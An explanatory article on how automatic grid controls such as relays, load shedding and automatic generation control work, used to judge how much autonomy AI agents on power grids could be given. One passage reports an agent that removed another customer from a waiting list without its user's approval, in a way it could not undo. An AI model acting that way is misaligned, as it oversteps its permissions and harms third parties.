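# Existing automatic grid controls as a baseline for judging AI agent autonomy

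## How a power grid is kept stable, and why machines act first

Automatic grid controls are devices and programs that change the state of an electricity network without human approval. They disconnect faulty lines, raise and lower the output of power stations and, in an emergency, cut off customers. Early versions relied on magnetism and spring tension, but digital ones now do most of the work. Research laboratories and software developers are now building AI agents for the same networks. These agents are systems built on language models that plan steps, call software tools and can carry out actions. Anyone who has to approve or refuse such an agent must decide what the grid's existing automation implies about letting it act.

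There are two views of what existing grid controls imply for AI agents. The first is that machine autonomy on the grid is old and accepted. A device can already black out part of a city within seconds without anyone's consent at the time, and the public tolerates this. On this view, an agent that acts unprompted breaks no principle, and the reviewer's job is to find out how well it performs. The second view is that engineers and regulators accepted only a set of narrow functions and checked each one before switching it on, so the existing controls are a poor precedent for anything broader. Judging these views requires some basic physics.

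### Supply, demand and frequency

Generators must produce electricity the instant customers use it because nobody can store it economically in large quantities, according to *August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's official report on the 2003 North American blackout. Batteries have loosened this constraint somewhat, though supply and demand still have to match from moment to moment. Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, already counts storage among the sources of quick reserve power in its *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020).

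A grid's frequency shows whether power supply matches demand. Grids carry alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second, and frequency is the number of complete cycles per second, measured in hertz (Hz). North American grids run at 60 Hz and the British grid at 50 Hz. Large conventional generators all spin in step with this cycle. When customers draw more power than the engines and turbines driving the generators provide, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning machines, so they slow down and frequency falls. A surplus of power speeds them up and raises frequency.

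The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) sets reliability standards for the continent's grids. Its explainer *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021) likens frequency to the water level in connected tanks. Pumps fill the tanks, customers drain them, and in steady conditions the level is the same everywhere. An automatic device in any substation can therefore determine the balance of the whole system by measuring frequency on its own wires, without a message from anyone.

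Large deviations cause vibrations that can damage turbine blades. Power stations also have their own protection that disconnects them when they run too slowly. If that happens during a shortage, the shortage gets worse.

The time available to respond depends partly on inertia, the energy stored in the rotating machines. NERC compares it to a spinning bicycle wheel, which keeps turning for a while after the brake touches it. Solar panels and batteries connect through power electronics and have no such inertia, although their controls can imitate it with varying success. In an example NERC gives from the western half of North America, frequency reached its lowest point about 10 seconds after a large generator failed. In Britain, automatic disconnection of customers begins at 48.8 Hz. If frequency fell steadily from 50 Hz at 0.125 Hz per second, a rate the British grid has exceeded, it would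 reach that threshold in 9.6 seconds. An operator could notice the fall in that time, but could hardly work out its cause, choose which districts to cut off and disconnect them.

### Voltage, active power and reactive power

Voltage is the push that moves electric charge through a wire. Unlike frequency, which in normal running is the same across the grid, voltage differs from place to place. *What is voltage?*, a public explainer from Great Britain's system operator, NESO, gives the example of 403,000 volts in northern England while the south-east is at 399,000. If voltage is too high, it can break down insulation and cause arcs. If it is too low, it can damage motors and, past a certain point, collapse uncontrollably.

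Controlling voltage means controlling reactive power. Active power, also called real power and measured in watts, does work such as heating a kettle or turning a fan. Reactive power is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields in and around equipment. It does no net work over a cycle, but motors and transformers cannot run without those fields. Injecting reactive power at a point on the grid raises the voltage there, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

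Commonwealth Associates' *Overview of the North American Electric Power System*, which reprints the blackout inquiry's introduction to the grid, explains that heavily loaded lines consume a great deal of reactive power, so it can travel only relatively short distances when it is needed most. A power station on the far side of the country can help hold up frequency but can do very little to raise a low local voltage. Most generators therefore have an automatic voltage regulator, which adjusts the machine's magnetic field to hold the voltage at its own terminals. Operators also adjust voltage by hand or by program. NESO's *How voltage reduction can ensure system stability* describes how staff instruct generators to change their output, and how they switch devices in and out, such as capacitors, which supply reactive power, and reactors, which absorb it.

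### Faults

A fault is an abnormal path for current, most often a short circuit. Lightning causes many faults, and so do overloaded lines that heat up, stretch and sag into trees. The current through a short circuit can destroy equipment if it persists. It can also push generators out of step with one another, in as little as a few cycles according to the blackout inquiry. One cycle on a 60 Hz system lasts about 17 thousandths of a second.

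A protective relay measures current, voltage or frequency and signals a circuit breaker, a switch strong enough to interrupt very large currents, to open when a set condition is met. Engineers call this a trip. *Electricity Transmission System Research and Development*, a 2021 review of automatic controls by the US national laboratory researchers Dagle and Schoenwald, gives the relay's operating time as about 5 milliseconds for most modern devices and as little as 2 for some advanced ones. These figures exclude delays that engineers add so that neighbouring relays act in the right order. The breaker then takes a few cycles of the alternating current to open. When lightning struck a British transmission line on 9 August 2019, the equipment cleared the fault within 80 milliseconds, and Ofgem treated that part of the day's events as routine.

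Reno and Blakely's *AI-Based Protective Relays for Electric Grid Resiliency* gives a time limit of roughly a quarter of a second for protection equipment in general. A person takes about that long to press a button when a light comes on, even without having to think, so a human operator could never have done this job.

### Who runs the grid and who owns it

A system operator is the organisation that balances supply with demand and keeps the transmission network within safe limits. Its staff work in a control room, where screens show power flows, voltages, frequency and alarms. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) lists their work as forecasting, scheduling and dispatching generation, evaluating the state of the grid, and restoring service after faults. Much of this work is preparation. Operators run the system so that it could lose its most important single line or generator at any moment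 and still stay within limits. At the time of the 2003 inquiry, North American policy gave them at most 30 minutes after a loss to return the system to a state where it could survive another.

The operator often does not own the wires. In Great Britain, NESO runs the national transmission system, while a separate company, National Grid Electricity Transmission, owns and maintains the pylons and cables in England and Wales. Distribution network operators run the local networks that reach homes and businesses. Other companies own the generators, and Ofgem licenses the larger ones but generally not the small ones on local networks. In North America, operators match supply and demand separately in each of about 100 balancing areas, and reliability coordinators watch over wider regions.

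Because of this division, an agent that works for one organisation has at most that organisation's powers. NESO, for example, can instruct a power station to change its output, but it does not own the relay on another organisation's transformer. A proposal that refers only to "the grid" therefore does not specify whose powers the agent would have.

### The layers of control

The table lists the main automatic layers and the human operator, with typical times taken mainly from Dagle and Schoenwald and from NERC. Individual installations differ.

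| Control | Typical response time | What it measures | What it may do | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | About 5 milliseconds to reach a result, plus a few cycles for the breaker | Usually current, voltage or frequency at its own location | Open particular circuit breakers | Engineers for the company that owns the equipment |
| Remedial action scheme (RAS): a pre-programmed response to a specified grid condition | Fast enough to stop the next failure in a chain | A specified event, such as the loss of a particular line, signalled over dedicated links | Carry out a chosen action, such as cutting generation at one end of a route and demand at the other | Engineers, from advance studies; the scheme is then armed to suit operating conditions |
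| Generator governor: a speed control on one machine | Milliseconds to seconds | The machine's own speed or local frequency | Raise or lower that machine's output | The generator's owner, within grid rules |
| Under-frequency load shedding (UFLS) | Fractions of a second to seconds after frequency crosses a threshold | Local frequency | Disconnect predefined blocks of customers in stages | Network companies and planners, under regional or national rules |
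| Automatic generation control (AGC): a central program | New data every 2 to 6 seconds; effect over 1 to 10 minutes | System frequency and power exchanged with neighbouring areas | Adjust generators that take part in the service | The balancing authority or system operator |
| Human operator | Minutes to hours | Data, alarms and forecasts for the whole system | Redirect generation, switch equipment, order cuts in demand | Employer's procedures, under licences and reliability standards |

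Great Britain's name for UFLS is low frequency demand disconnection (LFDD).

Dagle and Schoenwald observe that most of today's controls either act fast using only local measurements, or use data from the wider system but are generally slow and involve people. Fast controls are local because one that had to wait for a distant computer would often be too slow, and would fail whenever the link failed. Local control also gives the grid a fallback. If the links used for frequency control went down entirely, power stations would carry on at their last assigned output and their governors would keep sharing out the corrections. The system could keep running, though the risk would grow with time.

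A RAS is the exception in the table because it acts both quickly and over long distances. This requires its designers to work out beforehand which events it will respond to and what it will do about each.

Speed explains less of the case for AGC. A person could read a frequency meter every few seconds and send instructions to power stations, but doing this all day for many generators at once would be harder. The machine's advantage here is probably steadiness more than reaction time. A defender of agents can therefore fairly point out that "too fast for people" does not explain every permission automatic controls already have.

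### How an AI agent differs from a fixed rule

Most of the automatic layers work from settings, which are fixed numbers or rules that engineers choose in advance. For example, a relay might be set to disconnect one district when local frequency stays below 59.3 Hz for a tenth of a second. A technician can test the relay by feeding it an artificial signal, and a healthy relay will respond the same way to the same signal next year.

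An AI agent is given a goal and works out the steps itself, which may include steps that nobody listed. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by cyber security agencies from five countries, describes a language model connected to external tools, data sources, memory and a planning process. Such a system can pursue an objective that its user has only partly specified. The guidance's example is "minimise downtime for this server". On a grid, the objective might be to keep voltages in one region within limits at the lowest cost.

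AI agents also differ from automatic grid controls in repeatability. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its partners for operators of industrial control systems, notes that engineers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input does not always produce the same response. Developers can reduce the randomness, which makes a given test easier to repeat but does not solve the much larger problem of untested inputs.

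Reach depends more on design. A relay's wiring limits it to certain breakers, whereas an agent can use whatever tools and permissions its owner grants. An agent whose only tool opened a single breaker would have no more reach than a relay, but it might still use that tool at a moment its designers had not foreseen. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) reported a small case of this kind in August, unrelated to power grids, in which an agent carried out its user's request by removing another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved that step, and the agent could not undo it.

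CISA's categories show why both answers to the opening question are defensible. The agency counts ladder logic, the simple fixed programming of industrial controllers, as a form of AI, which puts relays and agents on the same scale. But its guidance is mainly about machine learning, language models and agents, because these raise more complex safety and security problems. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, and it tells operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. The Australian-led guidance would confine agents to low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This advice comes from security agencies and includes no measurements of how agents perform on a grid.

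Developers have so far mostly presented grid agents as assistants. The US government's Argonne National Laboratory calls its GridMind system a co-pilot for power system operators. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), a presentation on planning studies, shows a language model directing existing simulators. The simulators do the calculations, and the software logs every step.

Agents are also better suited to this kind of work because of their speed. A language model commonly takes seconds or longer to work through a problem, and an agent may need many such rounds, so it is too slow to clear a fault. It could plausibly take on some of the human operator's tasks, shown in the last row of the table, because the operator has a wide view of the grid and minutes to act. It could also draft the settings that the faster layers use. An agent that drafts settings would never send a command to a breaker, but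 an error in its work might still disconnect the wrong customers months later.

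## What protective relays are allowed to do

A protective relay is allowed to disconnect equipment without anyone reviewing the decision first. NERC's *Reliability Fundamentals of System Protection* (2010) distinguishes protection from control. Protection disconnects equipment to isolate a fault, or to prevent damage from abnormal voltage, current or frequency. Control mostly adjusts quantities such as voltage to keep them within limits, though some control systems also disconnect equipment to keep the wider grid intact.

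### From measurement to trip

A relay cannot directly measure a line at hundreds of thousands of volts, so instrument transformers produce small copies of the line's current and voltage, which wires carry to the relay. A digital relay samples these copies many times per cycle, performs a calculation and compares the result with its setting. If the result stays past the setting for the required time, the relay closes a contact. A battery then drives current through a coil in the breaker, which releases the mechanism that pulls the breaker's contacts apart. The battery is needed because a fault can cut off the substation's ordinary supply, and if the battery is dead, even a working relay cannot trip the breaker. NERC counts all these parts, including the wiring, as the protection system.

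An overcurrent relay uses the simplest calculation, tripping when current exceeds a threshold for long enough. Engineers often set the delay to shorten as the current rises, so a small excess may take seconds to cause a trip, while a short circuit may take a fraction of a second. However, a heavy load and a weak fault can produce the same current. A transformer can normally carry about 150% of its rated load for several minutes without damage, according to NERC's *Determination of Practical Transmission Relaying Loadability Settings V1.1* (2024), so its fault relay must not trip under such a load. If operators have an emergency rating for the transformer, the threshold must be at least 150% of the nameplate rating or 115% of the highest emergency rating, whichever is greater.

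A differential relay compares the current entering a piece of equipment with the current leaving it. If 1,000 amperes enter a healthy line, very nearly 1,000 leave it, and the difference stays near zero however heavy the load. During a short circuit on the line, current may flow in from both ends and none may flow out. If 6,000 amperes enter from one end and 3,000 from the other, the difference is 9,000 amperes and the relay trips. On a long line, this comparison requires a communication link between the two ends. The relay also needs accurate readings from its instrument transformers, which can err when a large current passes through the equipment to a fault elsewhere. Designers therefore make many of these relays trip only if the difference exceeds a set percentage of the current flowing through. *Dependability Versus Security* (Pond, Lu and Mack, 2009) calls this percentage restraint.

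A distance relay can work from one end of a line without a communication link to the other. It divides voltage by current to get an apparent impedance. Impedance is a circuit's opposition to alternating current, and each kilometre of line adds a known amount of it. A short circuit close to the relay therefore gives a lower apparent impedance than one further away, because there is less line in the path. Engineers express the relay's setting as a reach, the largest impedance at which it will trip.

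### Dependability and security

Protection engineers judge a relay by its dependability and security. Under the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers definitions that NERC uses, dependability is the degree of certainty that a relay will operate correctly, and security is the degree of certainty that it "will not operate incorrectly". Security in this sense is unrelated to cybersecurity. A relay fails on dependability if it doesn't act when needed or trips too slowly, and it fails on security if it acts when not needed or trips sooner than its design intended.

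If an engineer lowers a relay's threshold, the relay will catch fainter faults but will usually also trip for more harmless disturbances. Pond and Lu, who worked for the utility National Grid, and Mack, who worked for a relay manufacturer, describe a cycle familiar to engineers. A utility makes a relay more sensitive after it fails to trip, then is tempted to undo the change when the line trips needlessly years later. Pond and colleagues also say that one very sensitive type of ground-fault setting can respond to faults 1,000 miles away on high-voltage lines. Many utilities accept some needless trips from this setting because it clears faint faults quickly.

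The three engineers think that digital relays can reduce the trade-off. One suggestion is to delay only the most sensitive element by five to seven cycles, which slows the response slightly for the faintest faults but not for others. Another is to require a fall in voltage as well as a rise in current.

Communication between relays involves the same choice. In a permissive scheme, the relays at the two ends of a line trip at high speed only after each signals the other that it has detected a fault in the line's direction. In a blocking scheme, each relay trips unless the other signals that the fault is outside the line. If the link fails, a permissive scheme is slow to trip, while a blocking scheme is prone to trip for faults outside the line. The designer of an approval step for an AI agent must likewise choose whether the agent acts or waits when no answer arrives.

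*Line Protection* (Schweitzer, Whitehead and colleagues, 2010) quantifies these choices using fault trees, which combine the failure rates of individual parts into a failure rate for the whole scheme. The table converts some of the results into hours and years for one transmission line. "Shared errors" are failures that affect every set of equipment at once, mainly because engineers gave every set the same wrong setting or design.

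| Scheme | Time per year unable to clear every fault at full speed | Average time between unwanted trips |
|---|---|---|
| Basic permissive scheme | 22 hours | 43 years |
| Basic blocking scheme | 19 hours | 21 years |
| Duplicated permissive scheme, either set can trip | 1.5 hours | 37 years |
| Duplicated scheme, with shared errors | 10 hours | 36 years |
| Three sets, two must agree | 1.4 hours | 1,100 years |
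| Three sets, with shared errors | 10 hours | 510 years |

Duplicating the protection makes it about fifteen times more dependable but slightly less secure, because either set can now cause an unwanted trip. Voting among three sets restores the security but costs more, particularly if the substation needs a third battery and communication channel as well as a third relay. Errors shared by the sets remove most of the gain in dependability, and a third set does not recover it. In the model, thorough testing before the equipment enters service and careful review of settings and designs together cut the duplicated scheme's 10 hours to a little over 2.

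The absolute figures are uncertain because Schweitzer and colleagues measured relay failure rates in the field but estimated several other inputs, including the rate of shared errors. They also work for a relay manufacturer, and their paper argues that a utility can reasonably buy both of its relays from one company. That argument depends on their assumption that simultaneous hardware or software failures are very rare. The finding about settings has better support. They cite a study of 18 months of one utility's records, in which settings mistakes and other human errors caused 45% of incorrect operations and failed relays caused 4.5%.

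### Zones, backup and timing

A distance relay normally has three reaches, called zones. In the usual arrangement described by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, Zone 1 covers about 80% of the line and trips without deliberate delay. It stops short of the far end because a small measurement error could otherwise make it trip for a fault on the next line. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little beyond, and trips after a short delay. Zone 3 is a backup that clears a fault on a neighbouring line if the equipment there fails, so it reaches well past the end of the line and waits one to two seconds.

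The delays make sure that the nearest equipment acts first. Take an illustrative case with two lines in a row, A and B, and a short circuit on B:

| Time after the fault | If everything works | If B's breaker jams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 seconds | B's relay signals its breaker | B's relay signals its breaker |
| 0.15 seconds | B's breaker interrupts the current | Fault current continues |
| 0.20 seconds | A's backup relay has reset | A's backup timer is still running |
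| 0.40 seconds | Nothing further happens | A's backup relay trips |
| 0.45 seconds | A is still in service | A's breaker clears the fault |

In the second case, the fault lasts three times as long and the grid loses line A, which was healthy. Customers supplied from the substation between the lines may also lose power. If an engineer had set the backup to 0.12 seconds, line A would have tripped for every fault on line B. North American rules require owners to coordinate their relays for this reason. Texas RE's *Protection System Standards* (2024), a presentation by the body that oversees reliability rules in Texas, describes the aim as removing the minimum portion of the grid.

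Backup can also be local, meaning a second protection system in the same substation. NERC's *Transmission System Phase Backup Protection* (2011) compares local and remote backup. Local backup is usually faster and disconnects less equipment, but one event can disable both systems in the building. Remote backup shares no components with the relay it covers, and it can limit the damage when several things go wrong at one substation. However, it trips more slowly, causes a wider outage and needs a long reach, which makes the relay more likely to trip on heavy load.

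### A healthy line inside a backup zone

The last of those drawbacks is easy to show with arithmetic. For a line carrying load, the apparent impedance is

Z = V² / S

where V is the voltage between the line's conductors in kilovolts and S is the apparent power, which combines active and reactive power, in megavolt-amperes (MVA). The following figures are illustrative and describe no particular line.

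A 345-kilovolt line carries 1,000 MVA at normal voltage, so its apparent impedance is 345² / 1,000, or about 119 ohms. The line's zone 3 relay has a reach of 70 ohms, so the load is outside the zone. Other lines then fail, and this one takes over part of their power. Its load rises to 1,500 MVA and the voltage sags to 90%, or 310.5 kilovolts. The impedance falls to 310.5² / 1,500, or about 64 ohms, which is inside the zone. After the delay, the relay trips the line even though it has no fault.

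The line tripped because the voltage had sagged. At full voltage, the same 1,500 MVA would have given 79 ohms and the line would have stayed in service. Real distance relays also use the angle between voltage and current to help distinguish load from faults, and the example assumes that 70 ohms is the reach at the load's angle. A large flow of reactive power moves that angle closer to the angle of a fault.

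At 16:05:57 on 14 August 2003, a zone 3 relay tripped the Sammis–Star line in Ohio, although there was no fault. Several 345-kilovolt lines in the state had already tripped that afternoon after touching trees. Sammis–Star was carrying more than its emergency rating at depressed voltage, and its reactive flow was almost ten times what it had been earlier in the day. The task force found that the relay "operated as it was designed to do".

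The loss of Sammis–Star pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Over the next five minutes, another thirteen important lines tripped on zone 3 relays, or on zone 2 relays in Michigan that engineers had given a similarly long reach and no deliberate delay. All of these relays followed their settings. By 16:13 tens of millions of people had no electricity. The task force called the relays the common mode of failure that sped up the blackout's spread. The more usual term is common-cause failure, which means that several devices fail together because they share a design, a setting or a source of data.

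Better settings might have given operators between 15 minutes and an hour to cut demand in Ohio. The task force did not think that the relays had caused the blackout, but it thought that without those trips each line might have carried its overload for 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into something, as another Ohio line had done earlier that day. It conceded that no model could predict how long each line would last. Operators might also not have used the extra time well, because the alarm system at FirstEnergy, the utility concerned, had failed and its staff did not understand what was happening.

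### The loadability rule

In February 2004 NERC directed transmission owners to review their zone 3 settings on lines of 230 kilovolts and above. The task force wanted the review to also include important lower-voltage lines and any zone 2 relays with similar settings. A permanent standard, PRC-023, followed. It covers relay loadability, which is the amount of load a line can carry before its own protection trips it.

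Under the standard's most basic criterion, a relay must not trip at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating, using the rating for a duration close to four hours. Engineers test a distance relay with the voltage at 85% of normal and an angle of 30 degrees between voltage and current. NERC gives the longest permissible reach as

Z = 0.85 × V / (√3 × 1.5 × I)

where V is the rated voltage between conductors and I is the line's rated current. If the line in the example has a rating of 2,000 amperes, the limit is about 56 ohms. The 70-ohm setting would break the rule. With a reach of 56 ohms, the line would have stayed connected at 64. A deeper overload could still trip it, and owners may use other criteria where they suit the line better, such as 115% of a rating that the line can sustain for 15 minutes.

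Under the rule, relays keep full authority over short circuits. An overload usually leaves people some minutes to respond, and NERC wants protection not to interfere with operators' ability "to consciously take remedial action" in that time. Regulators moved decisions about overloads to the control room after seeing automatic devices act on overloads that people could have handled. Allowing an AI agent to disconnect overloaded lines would return some of that authority to an automatic system.

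The rule also reduced dependability. NERC acknowledged that in some cases the rule significantly limited a relay's ability to provide backup. Some utilities could compensate with local backup or with newer relays that have better-shaped zones.

### Loss-of-mains protection

Small generators on local networks, such as solar farms and small gas engines, are known as distributed generation and need a different kind of relay. If a breaker opens and separates a local network from the main grid while one of these generators keeps running, the network becomes an island. The island can endanger repair crews who believe the wires are dead, and nobody is controlling its voltage or frequency. If the breaker then closes while the island is out of step with the grid, the shock can damage equipment. Loss-of-mains protection disconnects the generator when its measurements suggest that the network has separated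 from the grid.

One type measures the rate of change of frequency, or RoCoF. The relay tracks frequency over several cycles, calculates how fast it is moving and trips if the rate exceeds a setting. An older British setting was 0.125 Hz per second. The idea is that an island rarely has exactly as much generation as demand, and that its few machines hold little energy, so its frequency should move quickly. Before any controls respond, the rate is approximately

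RoCoF = f × ΔP / (2E)

where f is the normal frequency, ΔP is the mismatch between generation and demand, and E is the energy stored in the rotating machines.

At 50 Hz, the frequency of an island with 20 megawatt-seconds of stored energy and a mismatch of 0.1 megawatts changes at 50 × 0.1 / 40, or 0.125 Hz per second. If a national grid with 200,000 megawatt-seconds suddenly loses 1,000 megawatts of generation, its frequency changes at the same rate, 50 × 1,000 / 400,000. A relay that measures only the local frequency gets the same number in both cases. In the second case, the generator it protects is still connected to the grid, and its output is needed to help cover the shortfall.

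The other type is vector shift protection. It measures the length of each voltage cycle and trips if one is abruptly longer or shorter than expected, which means the voltage wave has jumped in phase. A typical threshold of 6 degrees corresponds to a third of a millisecond on a 50 Hz system. Separation from the grid causes a phase jump because the generator's load changes suddenly. A short circuit on a distant transmission line can also cause one, because it redirects power flows and shifts the voltage angle over a wide area.

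Raising the threshold or adding a delay makes either relay more secure but leaves more real islands undetected. Even a sensitive RoCoF relay misses an island whose generation and demand balance, because ΔP is close to zero. One mistaken trip of a small generator matters little, but thousands of generators with the same setting can trip together when they all measure the same disturbance. Both types of relay disconnected generation during the British blackout of 9 August 2019.

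### The limits on a relay's authority

A distance relay at one end of a line uses three voltages and three currents, one of each for every phase, and sometimes a signal from the far end. It has no data on hospitals, prices or the state of the next region. Engineers can therefore list what might make it operate incorrectly and test those cases.

A relay can take just as few actions. It can open the breakers it is wired to, and some schemes can also reclose them after a fault, since most faults on overhead lines are temporary. Reclosing needs its own checks. During the 2003 blackout, the Argenta–Battle Creek line in Michigan reclosed automatically while the grids at its two ends were 70 degrees out of phase, because no device was there to prevent it. The task force found no evidence of harm to nearby generators, but thought such a safeguard worth studying.

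The settings stay fixed until a person changes them. Some digital relays can switch between several groups of settings as conditions change, but engineers write every group beforehand. Even fixed settings can be hard to inspect. Schweitzer and colleagues complain that digital relays moved much of the complexity from visible wiring into electronic files, and that many companies keep little or no documentation of them.

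Engineers also choose the settings for specific equipment. The reach of a distance relay depends on the impedance of one particular line, and its coordination delays depend on the surrounding breakers. If the owner rebuilds the line or the surrounding network changes, the old settings may be wrong even though the relay still works properly.

These limits restrict the harm one relay can do by itself, usually to the loss of the equipment it protects. They do much less to limit the harm from many relays acting together, as in 2003, when none of the zone 3 relays exceeded its authority. A fleet of AI agents, each able to open only one breaker, could fail in the same way if they all ran on the same model or read the same faulty data.

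## What frequency control and load shedding are allowed to do

Frequency controls balance supply and demand across the whole grid, whereas a protective relay protects one piece of equipment. Some frequency controls adjust generators by small amounts all day. Others cut power to whole districts, but only when frequency falls to a threshold engineers set in advance.

### From the loss of a generator to a stable frequency

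When a generator fails, the grid's other spinning machines make up for the lost power by giving up stored energy, which slows them down. The energy in a rotating machine is proportional to the square of its speed, so a 1% fall in speed releases about 2% of the energy. This gives the same formula as in loss-of-mains protection, RoCoF = ΔP × f₀ / (2 × E), where ΔP is now the lost power, f₀ the normal frequency and E the energy stored in all the grid's machines. If a 50 Hz grid that stores 200 gigawatt-seconds (GW·s) loses 1 gigawatt (GW), its frequency falls by 0.125 Hz per second. At that rate, it would reach Britain's first load-shedding threshold of 48.8 Hz in 9.6 seconds, or in 4.8 seconds if the grid stored half as much energy.

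In practice the fall in frequency slows, partly because motors wired directly to the grid turn more slowly as frequency drops and so draw less power. NERC's *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) analyses an event in Texas in which the loss of 759 megawatts (MW) left frequency 0.118 Hz low. Demand supplied nearly a quarter of the response and generator governors the rest.

A governor lets more steam, water or fuel into a turbine when the turbine slows. Engineers set the strength of this response as a percentage called droop, which is the change in frequency that would take the generator from zero to full output. A typical droop is 5%, or 3 Hz on a 60 Hz system. The governor also has a deadband, a range of small frequency deviations that don't trigger a response. With 5% droop and a deadband of 0.036 Hz, a 500 MW generator adds about 11 MW when frequency is 0.1 Hz low,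 unless it is already at full output.

Governors stop the fall in frequency but leave it below normal, because their extra output lasts only as long as the error does. This is deliberate. Dagle and Schoenwald explain that responding in proportion to the error makes generators across a whole grid share the work. If each governor instead tried to restore exactly 60 Hz, small differences between their measurements would make some generators raise their output while others lowered it.

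The remaining error is larger on smaller grids. According to NERC's figures, losing 1,000 MW leaves the eastern North American grid about 0.05 Hz low and the much smaller Texas grid about 0.15 Hz low.

Batteries can respond faster than most turbines because they have no valves to move or steam to wait for. They can respond only if they have stored energy and spare capacity, and if their owners have programmed them to do so. NERC warns that a faster response is not always better, since fast devices can interact and swing in opposite directions.

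The table shows how much the speed of the response matters after a 50 Hz grid loses 1 GW. The cases are illustrative and ignore the help from motors.

| Stored energy | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 200 GW·s | None | Frequency passes 48.8 Hz after 9.6 seconds and keeps falling |
| 200 GW·s | Governors add 1 GW steadily over 10 seconds | Lowest point about 49.4 Hz |
| 100 GW·s | Governors add 1 GW steadily over 10 seconds | Frequency passes 48.8 Hz after 8 seconds, so load shedding starts |
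| 100 GW·s | Batteries add 0.5 GW after 1 second, governors add 0.5 GW over 10 seconds | Lowest point about 49.25 Hz |

Governors that are fast enough on one day may therefore be too slow on another, when fewer heavy machines are running, even if every governor is set correctly. The system operator has to buy enough frequency response for the inertia it expects.

The Grid Code (NESO, 2025) contains the technical rules for anyone connected to Britain's grid. It defines a generator's primary response as the extra power it can deliver between 10 and 30 seconds after frequency starts to fall, with output building up over the first 10 seconds. Secondary response runs from 30 seconds to 30 minutes. Engineers measure both by feeding the plant's controls a false frequency signal that drops by 0.5 Hz over 10 seconds.

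### AGC as a feedback loop

Automatic generation control (AGC) takes over from the governors during the following minutes and brings frequency back to normal. A central program collects measurements, calculates how far its area is from balance and sends corrections to generators. It repeats this in a loop, so each new set of measurements includes the effect of earlier corrections.

In North America, each balancing area has its own loop. The area's target is the area control error, or ACE, in megawatts:

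ACE = (NI_A − NI_S) − 10B(F_A − F_S) − I_ME

- NI_A is the actual net interchange, the total power flowing out to neighbouring areas in MW. Imports count as negative.
- NI_S is the scheduled net interchange, the flow that the areas have agreed, in MW.
- B is the frequency bias, the area's expected contribution to correcting frequency, in MW per 0.1 Hz. By convention it is a negative number.
- F_A is the actual frequency and F_S the scheduled frequency, both in Hz.
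- I_ME is a correction for known errors in the meters, in MW, and is normally close to zero.

The factor of 10 converts the bias to MW per Hz. In the western grid, the formula has an extra term to correct clocks that keep time by grid frequency.

Suppose an area exports 20 MW less than scheduled, frequency is 0.02 Hz low, the bias is −100 MW per 0.1 Hz and the meters are accurate. Then

ACE = −20 − 10 × (−100) × (−0.02) = −20 − 20 = −40 MW

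The area is generating 40 MW too little. Half of that is its shortfall against schedule, and half is its share of the extra generation needed to raise frequency.

The bias term matters most after a large failure. In a grid of twenty equal areas, each might naturally respond by 100 MW per 0.1 Hz and use a bias of the same size. If one area loses a 1,000 MW generator, frequency settles 0.05 Hz low and every area contributes 50 MW. The areas that lost nothing each export 50 MW more than scheduled, but the frequency term cancels this, so their ACE is zero. In the area with the failed generator, net flow is 950 MW below schedule and the frequency term subtracts another 50 MW, so ACE is −1,000 MW. That area's program orders replacements for the whole loss, while the programs in the other nineteen leave their governors' extra output in place.

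Without the bias term, those nineteen programs would correct the extra exports by reducing generation while the grid was short of power. Nobody can calculate the bias exactly, because the natural response varies. NERC says early research found it better to set the bias too high than too low.

Texas and Quebec each form a single balancing area, so they need to control only frequency. Other areas must also control how much power they import and export, and combining the two goals can produce orders that look wrong if only frequency is considered. In one of NERC's examples, an area importing 10 MW too much should raise its output by 5 MW even though frequency is slightly high. An agent that responded to frequency alone would lower its output.

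### Dividing the correction

The program divides a correction among the generators that have agreed to take part. Each has a participation factor, the share of the correction it receives, which the operator can base on cost, market results or available capacity. Each also has a ramp limit, the fastest rate at which it can safely change output. In this illustration, three generators cover a shortfall of 40 MW:

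| Generator | Participation factor | Share of correction | Ramp limit | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 20 MW | 10 MW per minute | 2 minutes |
| B | 30% | 12 MW | 4 MW per minute | 3 minutes |
| C | 20% | 8 MW | 8 MW per minute | 1 minute |

A program that runs every four seconds will recalculate ACE 45 times before generator B finishes. If it added a new 40 MW order each time without allowing for orders already under way, its orders would total 600 MW in the first minute. Designers therefore smooth the error and limit the size and rate of the orders. An AI agent that repeatedly took readings and issued instructions would have the same problem with delayed effects, probably with less regular timing.

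AGC can use only the spare range of the participating generators. Operators keep restoring that range by arranging other generation, trades with neighbours or changes in demand, and AGC handles the remaining minute-to-minute variation. It does not, for example, start a power station that was due to be off all day.

NERC grades each area's performance. One measure multiplies the area control error (ACE) by the frequency error for each minute and averages the results over twelve months. An area scores well when its imbalance pushes frequency back toward normal and badly when it pushes frequency further away. Another measure sets a limit on ACE that tightens as frequency moves away from normal, and no area may exceed it for more than 30 consecutive minutes.

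An earlier measure was easier to satisfy without helping the grid. It averaged ACE over ten minutes and ignored frequency, so an area could offset five minutes of large error with five minutes of equally large error in the opposite direction. It also set no limit on ACE for 10% of the month. The industry eventually replaced it with the limit that depends on frequency. A performance target for an AI agent could have the same flaw, even if its formula is simple and its data are accurate.

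### When AGC has to stop

Feedback corrects many errors because their effects show up in the next measurement, but it fails when the measurement is wrong. Suppose an area is exporting 300 MW, exactly as scheduled, when the meter on its only line to a neighbour sticks at zero. The program calculates an error of −300 MW and raises generation. Exports rise, but the meter still reads zero, so the program keeps raising it. With a bias of −100 MW per 0.1 Hz, frequency would have to rise by 0.3 Hz before the frequency term cancelled the false −300 MW.

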